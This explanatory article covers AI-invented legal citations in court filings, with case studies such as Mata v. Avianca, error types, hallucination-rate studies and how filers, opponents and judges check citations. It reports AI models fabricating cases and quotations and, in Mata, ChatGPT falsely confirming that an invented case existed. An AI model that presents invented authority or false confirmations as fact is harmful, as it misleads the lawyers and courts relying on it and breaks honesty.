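# AI-generated advocacy in courts and the rules that govern it

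## How courts rely on advocates and check what they say

AI-generated advocacy is legal argument or evidence that an artificial intelligence (AI) system has produced, in whole or in part, for one side of a dispute. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, lawyers and self-represented litigants (people who appear in court without a lawyer) have used such systems to research the law and draft court papers. Some of these papers have cited court decisions that do not exist. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) identified more than 1,000 filings with invented citations in *Who Checks the Citations?*. Judges have responded with sanctions, which are penalties for misconduct in a case and range from a reprimand to dismissal. Many courts have also written rules on when filers may use AI and what they must disclose. Related problems include synthetic recordings offered as evidence and uncertainty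 about how far a well-made argument can sway a judge. All these problems arise because courts depend on the parties for information.

### How a court finds the law

The United States, England and most countries that took their law from England use an adversarial system, in which opposing parties present the law and facts and a neutral judge or jury decides between them. In an inquisitorial system, common in continental Europe, the judge leads the inquiry. American courts follow a working rule called party presentation, under which the court decides only the points the parties argue. In *Clark v. Sweeney* (2025), the Supreme Court reversed a federal appeals court that had granted a man convicted of murder a new trial on a ground he had never raised. The justices wrote that courts "call balls and strikes" and do not get a turn at bat. Six months later, in *Margolin v. NAIJ* (2026), they reversed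 the same appeals court for the same error.

Courts apply party presentation less strictly than those two reversals suggest. JD Supra's *Party Presentation At The Supreme Court* points out that for nearly every party that lost a point by failing to raise it, some court has taken up such a point anyway. The principle concerns which issues a court decides, so it does not stop a judge from looking up the law on an issue the parties have raised.

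More often, lack of time stops the judge. The federal trial court for the Southern District of New York, which sits in Manhattan, has 28 judgeships and received 12,798 filings in the year to 30 June 2026, according to the U.S. Courts' *Comparison of Districts* (2026). That is 457 new cases per judgeship, nearly two for every working day, on top of 624 already pending. The national average was higher, at 590 filings per judgeship in the year to September 2025, according to the U.S. Courts' *Weighted and Unweighted Filings per Authorized Judgeship* (2025). Many of these cases settle before a judge has to rule on anything difficult, but no judge with this many cases can research each disputed point from scratch, so judges naturally start with what the parties have written.

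Advocates write briefs, which set out a party's version of the facts and the law and argue that the law favours that party. A brief depends on its authority, meaning the statutes and earlier court decisions it cites to support its legal claims. In a common-law country, earlier decisions are a source of law, and a court must follow the rulings of the courts above it. Justice Thomas, concurring in *Margolin*, faulted the appeals court for breaking this rule by treating the Supreme Court's reading of a statute as open to re-examination once political conditions changed. Decisions from other regions, or from courts of the same rank, are not binding, but they still persuade because they show how another judge answered the same question. Because judges respect each other's work, an invented decision can mislead them.

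A case citation gives the location of a court decision. "925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019)" refers to a 2019 decision of the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, which should appear at page 1339 in volume 925 of the *Federal Reporter*, third series. A pincite adds the exact page of the cited material. Anyone can look up a citation in a subscription database such as Westlaw or LexisNexis, or in CourtListener, a free collection of American opinions.

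### The chain of safeguards

Courts trust advocates to state the law accurately, but several safeguards, which operate in a fixed order, can catch a false statement before a judgment rests on it.

Courts rely first on the advocate's duty of candour. Under a typical version, the Supreme Court of Missouri's *Candor Toward the Tribunal* (1985), a lawyer may not knowingly make a false statement of law to a court or leave one uncorrected. The lawyer must also disclose authority from the controlling jurisdiction that is directly adverse to the client if the other side has missed it. The ABA Journal's *Lawyers have a duty to disclose adverse legal authority* acknowledges that some lawyers find this counterintuitive because their job is to win. The duty has limits. The official comment in the Kansas Courts' *Rule 3.3* states that a lawyer need not give a "disinterested exposition of the law", and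 the word "knowingly" may excuse a lawyer who never looked. Even before AI arrived, lawyers did not always honour the duty. *Persuasion Through Candor*, a 2019 article on appellate practice, complained of lawyers who cited reversed decisions, quoted dissents without saying so and cut key words out of quotations.

Under Rule 11, the US federal civil rule on court papers, anyone who signs a filing certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into its contents. A signer who did not check cannot use ignorance as a defence. The rule covers self-represented litigants as well as lawyers, and it applies for as long as the signer relies on the paper. But the court cannot tell from a signature whether the signer made the inquiry or how thorough it was.

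Opposing counsel, who replies next, has a motive to find errors and usually knows the subject. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* (2026) calls opposing counsel's review the "next line of defense" after the filer's own checks. This review fails when the opponent has no lawyer or has one who does not look closely. In *Billups v. Louisville Municipal School District*, an age-discrimination suit that the article describes, the court held that opposing counsel should have reported the false citations but had not.

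After the reply, the papers go to the judge and the law clerks, who are lawyers that help the judge with research and drafting. They have good databases and no stake in the outcome, but little time. Liu and colleagues cite a series of decisions in which courts say that they and opposing parties are poorly placed to do the checking that filers skipped. Part of the difficulty is that checking takes them longer than it would have taken the filer. A filer can open a cited case in a minute, but a reader who cannot find the case must keep searching until satisfied that it does not exist.

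The last check is appeal, where judges consider many questions of law "de novo", or afresh, without deferring to the lower court. The Ninth Circuit (2026) applied that standard after a trial court dismissed an airline passenger's claim over bed bug bites, partly because the claim came too late. Fresh review can catch a false authority that everyone else missed, but only if the losing side pays for an appeal, and appellate judges also work largely from briefs.

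### Why a language model can invent a case

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the word, or piece of a word, that is likely to come next. It acquires this ability in training, from patterns in a very large body of writing. Legal citations are easy to imitate because their form is rigid: two party names, a volume number, an abbreviation, a page, a court and a year. A model can fill each slot with something plausible, such as a real airline or a volume from about the right decade, without looking the case up. Unless the product also connects the model to a search tool or a legal database, the same process produces both true and invented citations, and they look alike on the page. False content that a model presents as fact is usually called a hallucination. In law, hallucinations often favour the person asking, and the New York State Bar Association article suggests a reason,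 which is that models are more likely to give a wrong answer than to state that they have none.

False authority takes two main forms. A fabricated citation points to a decision that does not exist, or pairs one case's name with another's reference. A misrepresented authority is a real decision that the filer misquotes or cites for a point it does not support.

### *Mata v. Avianca*

The best-known example began as a small injury claim by Roberto Mata, who alleged that a metal serving cart struck his knee on an Avianca flight from El Salvador to New York in August 2019. In January 2023 the airline asked the court to dismiss his suit as too late. Mata had filed in February 2022, and the Montreal Convention, the treaty on airline liability, allows two years. His lawyers answered that Avianca's bankruptcy had suspended the two-year period.

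In *Mata v. Avianca*, Judge P. Kevin Castel later reconstructed how the plaintiff's lawyers supported that answer. Steven Schwartz, who did the research, had practised only in state courts, and his firm's research service gave limited access to federal cases. He turned to ChatGPT, which he thought was a kind of search engine. He first asked it to "argue that the statute of limitations is tolled [paused] by bankruptcy", and it replied with general statements but no cases. He then asked for supporting case law, specific holdings and more cases, and ChatGPT produced descriptions of decisions to match each request.

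Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that federal court, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the filing of 1 March 2023. LoDuca read it for flow and grammar but did not look up any of the cases it cited. Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers replied that they could not find most of the cited decisions, and named seven of them. They added that the few they had found did not support the claims they were cited for. LoDuca passed this reply to Schwartz without reading it, and neither man withdrew any part of the filing.

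The judge then searched for the cases, could not find several, and in April ordered LoDuca to file copies of nine decisions. LoDuca got more time by telling the court that he was on vacation, although Schwartz was the one away. On 25 April he swore to an affidavit that Schwartz had written, attaching what purported to be copies or excerpts of eight of the nine. Six of the eight were invented, including *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, cited as 925 F.3d 1339. It began as a claim over one man's death, turned into another man's complaint about an overbooked flight, and stopped without a conclusion. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish". The Eleventh Circuit's clerk confirmed that the decision was not authentic, and the printed volume has a different case at that citation. Another invented decision, *Petersen v. Iran Air*, cited itself as precedent. The ninth decision, which the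 lawyers admitted they could not find, combined the name of a real Supreme Court case with the citation of an unrelated case.

Schwartz acknowledged using ChatGPT on 25 May, after the judge had ordered LoDuca to show why he should not be sanctioned. Schwartz had already asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, and it had replied that the case "does indeed exist".

On 22 June 2023 Castel found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith. Carelessness would not have been enough for sanctions, because the court had begun the proceedings itself. LoDuca had made no inquiry before signing and had lied about the vacation. Schwartz had looked for *Varghese*, failed to find it and said nothing. The judge treated this as conscious avoidance, which means being aware that something is very probably true and deliberately not confirming it. The two men and their firm had to pay a joint penalty of $5,000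 and write to their client and to each judge named as the author of an invented opinion. Castel did not object to lawyers using a reliable AI tool. He wrote that the record would have looked "quite different" if the lawyers had confessed in March or April.

The duty of candour and the signature requirement therefore failed as safeguards for almost three months. The opponent's reply identified the problem within two weeks. The judge's own search also worked, though resolving the matter took several orders, a hearing and a 34-page opinion. Appeal played no part in the discovery. These checks may be less reliable in other cases, because Avianca's lawyers needed to research the same narrow point anyway and the inventions were crude enough to fail a simple search. If nobody checks, there is also no opinion recording what was missed.

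### Existence, support and soundness

A reader checking a legal argument has to answer three questions, each harder than the last: whether the cited authority exists, whether the brief describes it accurately, and whether the argument based on it is sound.

Checking whether a cited case exists mostly means looking up its citation. This can still be difficult because some real decisions are unpublished or hard to obtain. Schwartz testified that he had assumed this was why he could not find the missing cases.

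A reader can tell whether an authority supports a claim only by reading and understanding the decision. The text of *Varghese* cited *In re Rimstat*, a real case with a correct citation, on the effect of a bankruptcy stay, but *Rimstat* is about sanctions for attorney misconduct and does not discuss the stay. Castel found that only one of the genuine authorities in the March filing fully supported the point for which the lawyers cited it, and one other partly did. Software has the same difficulty. The best automated checker that Liu and colleagues tested reliably spotted non-existent cases and mismatched names but was weaker on wrong pincites, altered quotations and misstated holdings.

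Deciding whether an argument is sound takes legal judgement. A database lookup cannot settle, for example, whether an airline's bankruptcy pauses the treaty's two-year limit. In *Ireland v. AMR Corporation* (2014), which concerned a passenger on a flight to Jamaica, the Eastern District of New York had held that it does not. That ruling came from a trial court of equal rank, so it did not bind Castel, and the duty to disclose controlling authority did not oblige Mata's lawyers to mention it. Castel reached the same result in a separate decision on the day of the sanctions and dismissed the suit. He did not punish the lawyers for being wrong about the treaty, explaining in his sanctions opinion that a statement of law is not sanctionable merely because it is incorrect and that a long-shot theory may be legitimate. An advocate who accurately quotes real cases to support a weak argument has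 usually broken no rule, so the opponent and the judges have to expose the weakness, at trial and on appeal.

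## How AI produces false authority and how often it reaches courts

Liu and colleagues studied court cases about false authority and sorted the errors into five types: a case that does not exist, a case name that does not match its citation, a wrong page, an altered quotation, and a misstated holding (the point of law that a court decides).

### Five types of error

The simplest type of false authority is a case that does not exist. In *Sims v. Souily-Lefave*, a federal suit in Nevada, a self-represented plaintiff cited a non-existent case, "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", in a 2025 filing.

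A citation that pairs a case name with another case's number is a little harder to catch, because the number still leads to a real decision. In *Bevins v. Colgate-Palmolive* (2025), a plaintiff's attorney in Pennsylvania cited *Tinch v. Video Indus. Servs.* as a state appeals court decision of 27 March 2019, with the Westlaw number 2019 WL 1396975. That number belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob*, a decision that a federal court in New York issued on 28 March 2019.

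In a wrong-page error, the case is real but the pincite points to a page that does not contain the cited material. People made this error long before they had language models. Judges rely on pincites because opinions can be long, and in *SASC v. School Supply Connection* (2024) a federal court in Ohio warned an attorney that it would disregard citations without them. In April 2026 Sullivan & Cromwell (2026), a large New York law firm, sent a bankruptcy judge a list of corrections to its own filings. One correction changed the page cited in a 2025 decision from 33 to 36. The firm blamed AI for some of the errors and its own staff for others, but the list does not show which caused this one.

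An altered quotation attributes words to a court that it did not write. The plaintiff in *Harris v. Take-Two Interactive Software* (2025) quoted the Supreme Court's decision in *Chambers v. NASCO* (1991) on courts' "inherent power to police themselves and to sanction bad-faith litigation conduct". The quotation does not appear in *Chambers*, but it looks right because the decision does concern the power to punish bad faith.

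The last type is the misstated holding. In *Jakes v. Youngblood* (2025), a defamation suit in Pennsylvania, the defendant's attorney cited *Blackwell v. Eskin*, a real state appeals decision. The attorney said the *Blackwell* court had emphasised that a plaintiff must show the precise content and origin of a defamatory statement, even where the statement is upsetting. *Blackwell* does not discuss how a complaint must identify the defamatory words, but a reader has to go through the whole opinion to discover this.

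One citation can contain several of these errors at once. The mix of errors also seems to be changing. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes *Fletcher v. Experian*, a February 2026 opinion from the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit. The court said the errors are now often false quotations and statements of law attributed to real cases, which it considered harder to recognise than wholly fake cases.

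### Why models guess

A model usually supplies a case rather than replying that it knows of no suitable one. Adam Kalai and colleagues proposed an explanation in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). According to Demir's summary in *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), they traced hallucination to mistakes in the simpler task of telling valid statements from invalid ones. The mistakes persist because developers train and score models in ways that reward answering over admitting ignorance.

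A test that awards one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know" rewards guessing whenever a model has any chance of being right. A model with a one-in-ten chance earns 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by admitting ignorance. If the test instead deducted *c* points for each wrong answer, guessing would raise the model's average score only when its probability of being right exceeded *c*/(1 + *c*). With a deduction of nine points, that threshold would be 90%.

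Lawyers' situation is closer to the second test. A wrong citation can lead to sanctions, while an honest "none found" means an extra search. Demir knows of no empirical estimate of how much worse the wrong citation is, so how large the penalty should be is a matter of judgement.

Demir also used CaseHOLD, a set of passages from American court opinions, to test how current models behave when the right answer is missing. Each passage cites a case and originally stated its holding in brackets. The dataset hides the holding, and the model must pick it from five candidates. Demir added a sixth option, "none of these", to all 5,314 passages in the test set. In 1,670 of them, Demir also replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case, which made "none of these" the right answer.

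Six general-purpose language models took the test in October 2026. When no listed holding was correct, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash still picked one 38% of the time, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna 67%, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 81%, and OpenAI's much older GPT-4o-mini 86%. On one passage citing *In re Bernal*, all six chose the same wrong holding. When the correct holding was listed, each model declined to choose in fewer than 8% of passages.

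Ignorance of the law does not fully account for these results. When given a case's citation without the surrounding passage, the strongest models picked its holding about three times in four, compared with one in five by chance. Jev, a model from TypeSafe, provides better evidence for the incentive explanation. It returns a probability for each option instead of writing text, and TypeSafe trains it to make those probabilities match actual outcomes. Jev picked a wrong holding 30% of the time, less often than any of the six other models, but it also declined to answer for 26% of the passages that did have a correct answer. The comparison is only suggestive because Jev differs from the others in more than its scoring.

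The test is a limited guide to drafting because it is multiple choice, and the models could not search and ran at their lowest reasoning settings. More reasoning might help, though Demir cites *AbstentionBench* (2025), which found that training a model to reason can make it worse at declining to answer.

### Invented citations across model generations

Many lawyers expected better models to solve the problem of invented citations. Liu and colleagues tested this by giving the same 92 prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT models, from the first GPT-3.5 model to GPT-5.1 in late 2025. Each had been the default in the free version of ChatGPT, so self-represented litigants were likely to use it. The prompts asked for legal documents like those in which courts had found invented citations.

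The models produced more than 8,000 case citations, and the researchers looked them all up in CourtListener and Westlaw. They counted only fabricated citations, including real reporter references attached to the wrong case name. For example, one model cited *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas* at 995 F.2d 348, where *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* appears. They did not count altered quotations or misstated holdings, so the results are a lower bound on the total amount of false authority.

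The early GPT-3.5 models invented about 25% of their citations. The rate fell to 1.23% with the best GPT-4o release, from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1. That is more than five times the GPT-4o rate, though still about a quarter of the GPT-3.5 rate. A statistical test put the probability of such a gap arising by chance at about one in a thousand. The comparison is slightly biased against GPT-5.1 because the researchers used the best of several earlier results, which was probably due in part to luck. But luck is unlikely to explain a fivefold difference, and the results don't support the idea that the rate falls steadily with each new model.

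The newer models also cited more cases per document, and the cases were less well known. The median case that GPT-3.5 cited had more than 500 later citations, while the median for GPT-4o models was as low as 105. Lesser-known cases may suit a client's facts better, but they are harder to verify. The GPT-4o models cited the most obscure cases and had the lowest error rate, so citing obscure cases does not seem to explain why models invent more.

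A small risk of error in each citation becomes a larger risk over a whole brief. If each citation has probability *p* of being false, independently of the others, the chance that a brief with 15 citations contains at least one false citation is 1 − (1 − *p*)^15. This is about 17% at GPT-4o's rate of 1.23%, about 64% at GPT-5.1's 6.57%, and nearly 99% at the early models' 25%. With 30 citations, the GPT-4o figure rises to 31%. To keep the risk for a 15-citation brief below 1%, the rate of false citations could be no higher than about one in 1,500.

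Treating citation errors as independent is a simplification. A model with little information about a topic may invent most of the cases in a brief, as ChatGPT did in *Mata*. If errors cluster like this, fewer briefs contain a false citation than the formula predicts, but the affected briefs contain several. The formula also applies only to unchecked drafts.

The ChatGPT series stops in late 2025, and newer models have since replaced GPT-5.1. In Demir's test, which asked models to choose a holding from a list, GPT-6 Luna made fewer wrong choices than GPT-4o-mini. This suggests some progress among OpenAI's cheaper models, but the result cannot extend the ChatGPT series, which tracks how often models invent cases while drafting.

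Courts might have more to check even if the error rate falls. Liu and colleagues cite an argument by Cheng-chi Chang based on the Jevons paradox, in which making a resource cheaper to use can increase total consumption of it. If AI makes filings cheap to write, people will file more of them, and the number of false citations can grow even as the share of citations that are false falls.

### Tools built for lawyers

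Legal publishers sell AI research tools that use retrieval-augmented generation. These tools first search a database of real cases and statutes, then give the results to a language model, which writes an answer from them. This should make invented cases rarer. But the search may return the wrong cases, and the model may misstate what the courts decided in the right ones.

In the standard study, circulated in 2024 and published in 2025, Varun Magesh and colleagues found hallucinations in 17% to 33% of queries to commercial tools, some of which the sellers had marketed as hallucination-free. The commercial products were Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, according to Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* An earlier study by the same research group had put the rate for general-purpose models at 58% or more, according to Demir.

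People still quote the 17% to 33% range, as in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), but it describes old products. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution for that reason. The range is also a share of queries, while the 6.57% from Liu and colleagues is a share of citations, so comparing 17% with 6.57% doesn't show that the specialist tools were worse. Sellers offer their own figures for current products. Thomson Reuters' *When AI Hallucinations Hit the Courtroom* claims over 95% accuracy for professional tools built on curated databases such as Westlaw, which the company owns. Even taken at face value, that claim allows for errors in up to one answer in twenty.

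Recent cases show that the risk remains. In April 2026, in *United States v. Farris*, the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit found errors in a brief that a lawyer had prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel. LLRX infers from the opinion that the lawyer used the tool after August 2025, long after the Magesh study. According to the legal data company Vaquill, the court warned that a new tool can still make errors even if it comes from a trusted supplier.

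On 2 October 2026, in *Mercante v. Tarzia*, the federal court for the Eastern District of New York reviewed filings whose author, Demir reports, similarly admitted taking propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. This kind of error is to be expected from a tool with a real database behind it. The cases it cites are likely to exist, which may reassure the user, but the tool may misstate what they decided.

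### How many cases courts have identified

The most widely used count comes from *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions worldwide maintained by Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher. A decision qualifies if the court did more than mention AI in passing and concluded, or at least suggested, that a party had relied on hallucinated material. Charlotin also includes some decisions in which the court suspected AI use but did not confirm it, which he describes as a judgement call.

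Charlotin's database contained 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026. In June the law firm Steptoe put the total at more than 1,600. When Demir consulted the database on 19 October, it contained 2,203 cases, of which 1,264 dated from 2026. Charlotin had added nearly five cases a day since May. In 933 cases, or 42%, someone had cited a real authority for a proposition it does not support. A month later, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) still gave the total as more than 2,000.

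About two-thirds of the cases in the database on 10 October (1,492 of 2,184) came from the United States, according to Vaquill. A separate count, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), reached 100 British cases in October, including suspected ones.

### Who files false authority

Most of the American cases involve people without lawyers. Vaquill downloaded the database on 12 October 2026 and found 885 US entries for self-represented litigants and 587 for lawyers. The remaining 20 or so involve others, such as expert witnesses, prosecutors and judges. Liu and colleagues report that the self-represented share has risen every year, though the latest rise looks small. Pfefferkorn downloaded the same database a year earlier and found 160 American cases with self-represented litigants and 114 with lawyers, so the self-represented share of the two groups rose from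 58% to about 60%.

Part of any such rise may come from more people going to court without a lawyer, rather than from how people use AI. Their share of federal filings grew from 11% to 17% between 2020 and 2025, though Georgetown Law cautions that the data do not prove that AI caused the growth.

Cases involving lawyers have multiplied as well. Vaquill counted 4 American entries from 2023, 14 from 2024, 207 from 2025 and 361 from 2026 up to 12 October. Pfefferkorn identified 129 firms and government offices behind the 114 lawyer cases from June 2023 to October 2025. Half were solo practices, and another 40% had between 2 and 25 lawyers. Only two firms, K&L Gates and Morgan & Morgan, had more than 1,000 lawyers. Five lawyers appeared in more than one case, including one whom courts faulted in four cases within 30 days.

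These figures do not show that a solo lawyer is more likely to file false authority than a lawyer at a large firm. Pfefferkorn says that small and solo practices dominate the American profession, but does not compare their share of the cases with their share of court work, so the 90% could reflect the make-up of the profession, a real difference in risk, or both. A real difference is plausible because solo lawyers have fewer colleagues to check a draft, and some, like Schwartz in *Mata*, have limited access to research databases.

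The split between plaintiffs and defendants is easier to interpret, since nearly every lawsuit has both. Plaintiffs' lawyers were responsible in 64 of Pfefferkorn's 114 cases and defendants' lawyers in 35. The other 15 were matters such as bankruptcy and probate, which do not divide neatly into two sides. Firm size may again explain some of the gap, if plaintiffs hire small firms more often. Sometimes both sides are at fault. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a dispute over legal fees that Steptoe describes, each side filed briefs with citations that AI had invented.

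Court records seldom identify the software. Vaquill found a named tool in only 117 of the 587 entries for American lawyers. ChatGPT or another GPT model appeared in about 57 of those, and a product made for lawyers appeared in 30 to 40. These figures probably reflect the tools' popularity more than their reliability, and nobody has counted how many lawyers use each tool without incident.

Government lawyers have also filed false authority. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a federal court found that an assistant US attorney had knowingly submitted a brief with fabricated quotations and misstated holdings. He had drafted it with a generative AI tool and had not verified its contents. He has since left the post.

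The Sullivan & Cromwell case shows how false authority can get past a firm with ample resources and strict rules. On 9 April 2026 the firm, acting for the liquidators in the Prince Global Holdings case, asked the federal bankruptcy court in Manhattan for emergency orders. Part of the request was *ex parte*, meaning that the firm wanted an order before the other parties had notice of it. A judge deciding such a request has no opponent's reply to rely on.

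Another firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, found the errors and alerted Sullivan & Cromwell. Andrew Dietderich, a partner at Sullivan & Cromwell, learned of them a week after the filing. On 18 April he wrote to the judge to apologise, said that the motion contained AI hallucinations, and attached corrections to 21 of its paragraphs. Many of the corrections concerned real decisions. The motion had quoted one court as finding that defendants had "obscured the disposition of estate assets". The corrected version quotes only a "cause for concern" that a defendant might move or conceal assets, which gives the liquidators weaker support.

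The firm had required its lawyers to complete two training modules before using AI tools, and told them in the training to "trust nothing and verify everything". Dietderich wrote that the firm's policies on AI "were not followed", and that its separate review of citations had also missed the errors. The firm then re-read everything else it had filed in the case. It found wrong page numbers, misquoted rules and incorrect report titles, but believed that none of these errors came from AI.

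### Why the count covers only detected cases

Charlotin states that the database does not track every false citation. It includes a false authority only if someone notices the error, the court discusses it in a decision, and Charlotin learns of the decision. It therefore omits cases that settle before anyone checks the citations. It also omits errors that the filer corrects after an opponent points them out, if the judge never writes about them.

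The count can therefore rise for several reasons. There is evidence that more people are filing AI-written papers. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. Opponents and judges have also learned what to look for since *Mata*, and judges may now be more willing to write about what they find. The count does not show how much each cause contributes, so if it doubles, that does not mean the number of false citations has doubled.

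Some errors are also easier to detect than others, which skews the mix that gets recorded. Fabricated citations were the most common type in the database up to mid-December 2025, according to Social Science Space, but they are also the easiest to find. A misstated holding is found only if someone reads the case, so misrepresented authority probably accounts for a larger share of errors than the 933 recorded matters suggest.

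In other respects the count may overstate the problem. Some entries rest on suspicion, such as an Australian appeal from May 2023 in which the court thought a self-represented man had "perhaps" had help from a program like ChatGPT. Others record a warning but no penalty. Each entry covers one case, however many false citations it contains. Charlotin's entry for *Mata* lists ten fabricated cases, seven misrepresented ones and a false quotation.

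Nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings courts have received, so a rate cannot be calculated from the number of known incidents. The 1,492 known American cases accumulated over more than three years, while the federal court in Manhattan alone received nearly 13,000 new cases in a single year. The number of known incidents looks low, given that an unchecked 15-citation draft from GPT-5.1 has a 64% chance of containing an invented case. Either most people who draft with AI check their citations before filing, or many false ones go unnoticed.

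## How citations are checked and why false ones get through

Everyone from the filer to the judge can assume that someone else has looked up a case, and in several recent disputes nobody had. Some of these people now use software to help check citations.

### The filer

Anyone who cites a case ought to read it first. In *Noland v. Land of the Free, L.P.* (2025), the California Court of Appeal found that Amir Mostafavi had not. He represented a leasing agent who had sued over unpaid wages and commissions. He drafted her appeal briefs, "enhanced" them with ChatGPT, and used other AI platforms to check the results for mistakes. He then filed the briefs without reading the enhanced versions.

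Of the 23 case quotations in the opening brief, 21 were fabricated. Most of the cases were real, so someone who checked only whether each case existed would have accepted most of the citations. Mostafavi quoted *Schimmel v. Levin* on repeated motions for summary judgment (a ruling without a trial), but that decision never mentions summary judgment. He also quoted *Heckert v. MacDonald* on "frivolous litigation tactics", but neither "frivolous" nor "tactics" appears in it.

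Mostafavi argued that his legal points were sound despite the errors. The judges found no merit in those points and said that real cases he had not cited could not excuse the invented quotations. They published their opinion as a warning that no court filing should contain a citation that the responsible attorney has not personally read and verified.

A second lawyer's signature on a brief does not guarantee that the lawyer has read it. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen* (2026), a dispute over legal fees in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi, both sides filed invented citations. On each side, an out-of-state lawyer wrote the briefs and a local lawyer co-signed them. The court's rules make the local lawyer responsible for how the case is run, yet three of the briefs cited a total of six non-existent cases.

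The plaintiff's lawyer, Kathleen Wilson, had used a drafting program called First Drafts and verified nothing. The city's lawyer, Kathryn Williams, had used research software that she said covered the states where her firm usually practised, which did not include Mississippi. When the judge expressed concern, Williams said that the software did cover Mississippi after all. She was a partner at the firm, and its policy required lawyers to verify the software's output.

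The local lawyers had not used AI and did not know that their colleagues had. Shauncey Ridgeway used to discuss the substance of drafts with Wilson but did not look at the citations. Mark McClinton had let Williams sign his name to earlier filings he had not read, and she did the same with these. Judge Sharion Aycock called the case a prime example of the risk of acting as a "rubberstamp" and removed all four lawyers from it. By then, two months after apologising at the hearing, Wilson had filed two more papers with invented authorities, this time in a Louisiana bankruptcy court.

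### The opponent

In *Withers*, the opponent's motive to look for errors did not help. The city's summary judgment brief cited *Miller v. City of Greenville*, a supposed 1971 Mississippi decision that does not exist. The plaintiff's lawyers responded with a brief that cited two non-existent cases. All four lawyers learned from Judge Aycock's order of 10 December 2025 that their own filings cited invented cases. The judge's account of the case mentions no warning from either side about the other's citations.

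Courts have begun to count it against a party if it fails to report an opponent's fabricated citations. In *Noland*, the judges found the appeal frivolous and ordered Mostafavi to pay $10,000 to the court. They awarded the other side nothing because the defendants had not alerted them to the fabrications and seemed to have learned of them only when the court raised the issue. The law library at the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2025) called this an unexpected turn in a familiar kind of case.

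Bloomberg Government's opinion article *Detecting AI Misconduct by Opposing Counsel Is a Lawyer's Duty* relies on the refusal in *Noland* to argue that professional rules oblige lawyers to look for an opponent's AI errors. The decision gives that argument limited support. The judges refused the money partly because the defendants had filed no sworn statement of what the appeal had cost them. They also wrote that paying the opponent would be appropriate in some cases, and did not say that the defendants' lawyers had broken any rule.

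The Hennepin County District Court in Minneapolis went further two months later, in *Nuvola, LLC v. Wright* (2025). According to the ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on 'non-offending counsel' for AI missteps* (2026), the court found it "troubling" that a lawyer had not checked his opponent's citations, which were to cases that did not exist. It said that lawyers must respond to each other's arguments, and that this includes a "basic cite-check" of the other side's cases. It imposed no sanction on him, because he had cited no false cases himself. The federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit, in Chicago, has also faulted lawyers for missing an opponent's invented citations.

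Thomas Wilkinson, a member of the American Bar Association's ethics committee, told the ABA Journal that sanctioning lawyers for missing an opponent's false citations, when their own submissions are accurate, would be "somewhat of a slippery slope". The rules on signing papers and on candour concern what a lawyer puts before the court, and a lawyer who overlooks someone else's false citation has not put anything false before it. April Dawson, a law professor who tracks these rulings, bases a lawyer's obligation to check an opponent's citations on the duty to the client. A lawyer who reads the cases an opponent relies on, as a good advocate should, will notice when one cannot be found.

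The two positions are close in practice. Wilkinson accepts that a judge who is disappointed with a lawyer's diligence may refuse the relief the lawyer wants. He also says that lawyers used to double-check an opponent's citation only if it looked odd or supported an unusual point, and that judges no longer accept this. So far, courts have mostly enforced the duty to check an opponent's citations by withholding money.

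Courts reward opponents who check citations. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reports that a court in an Illinois case ordered a law firm and one of its partners to pay $59,500 to the firm that had discovered their fake citations. The California Courts Newsroom's *C.A. Says Pro Pers Must Pay Sanctions for Fake AI-Generated Citations* (2026) reports that in August 2026 a California appeals court ordered a married couple who had represented themselves to pay their opponents' legal fees for the appeal. The couple had relied on non-existent authorities and invented quotations.

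These payments matter because the opposing lawyer's client pays for the checking first. If every citation in the brief is genuine, the client receives no award to cover that expense. A client with a small claim may therefore reasonably decide not to have the citations checked.

### The clerk and the judge

In *Noland*, the court found invented citations that the defendants had missed. The judges wrote that they had spent "excessive time" on a straightforward appeal, first trying to track down the invented authority and then researching the issues without the help a brief should give. The disruption was greater in *Withers*. Judge Aycock could not rely on briefs containing false citations to decide the city's request for summary judgment, so she paused the case and cancelled a trial set for 23 March 2026.

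Other judges describe a similar burden. Judge Marina Garcia Marmolejo of the Southern District of Texas received a brief that cited only one real case, which the opponent had supplied. Her courthouse in Laredo has one of the busiest dockets in the country, and Bloomberg Government quotes her as writing that it had "scant resources to spare" for finding false citations. In New York, Magistrate Judge Lee Dunst found that five cases in a plaintiff's motion did not exist. He then had to survey the law on attorney misconduct instead of deciding what he called "a routine matter of civil procedure".

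### False authority in court orders

Judges are more exposed to false citations when a party drafts the court's decision. In many state courts, judges commonly ask a lawyer to prepare a proposed order, which the judge then edits or signs as written. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, notes this practice in its account of a Georgia divorce case in which a lawyer apparently drafted the trial court's order.

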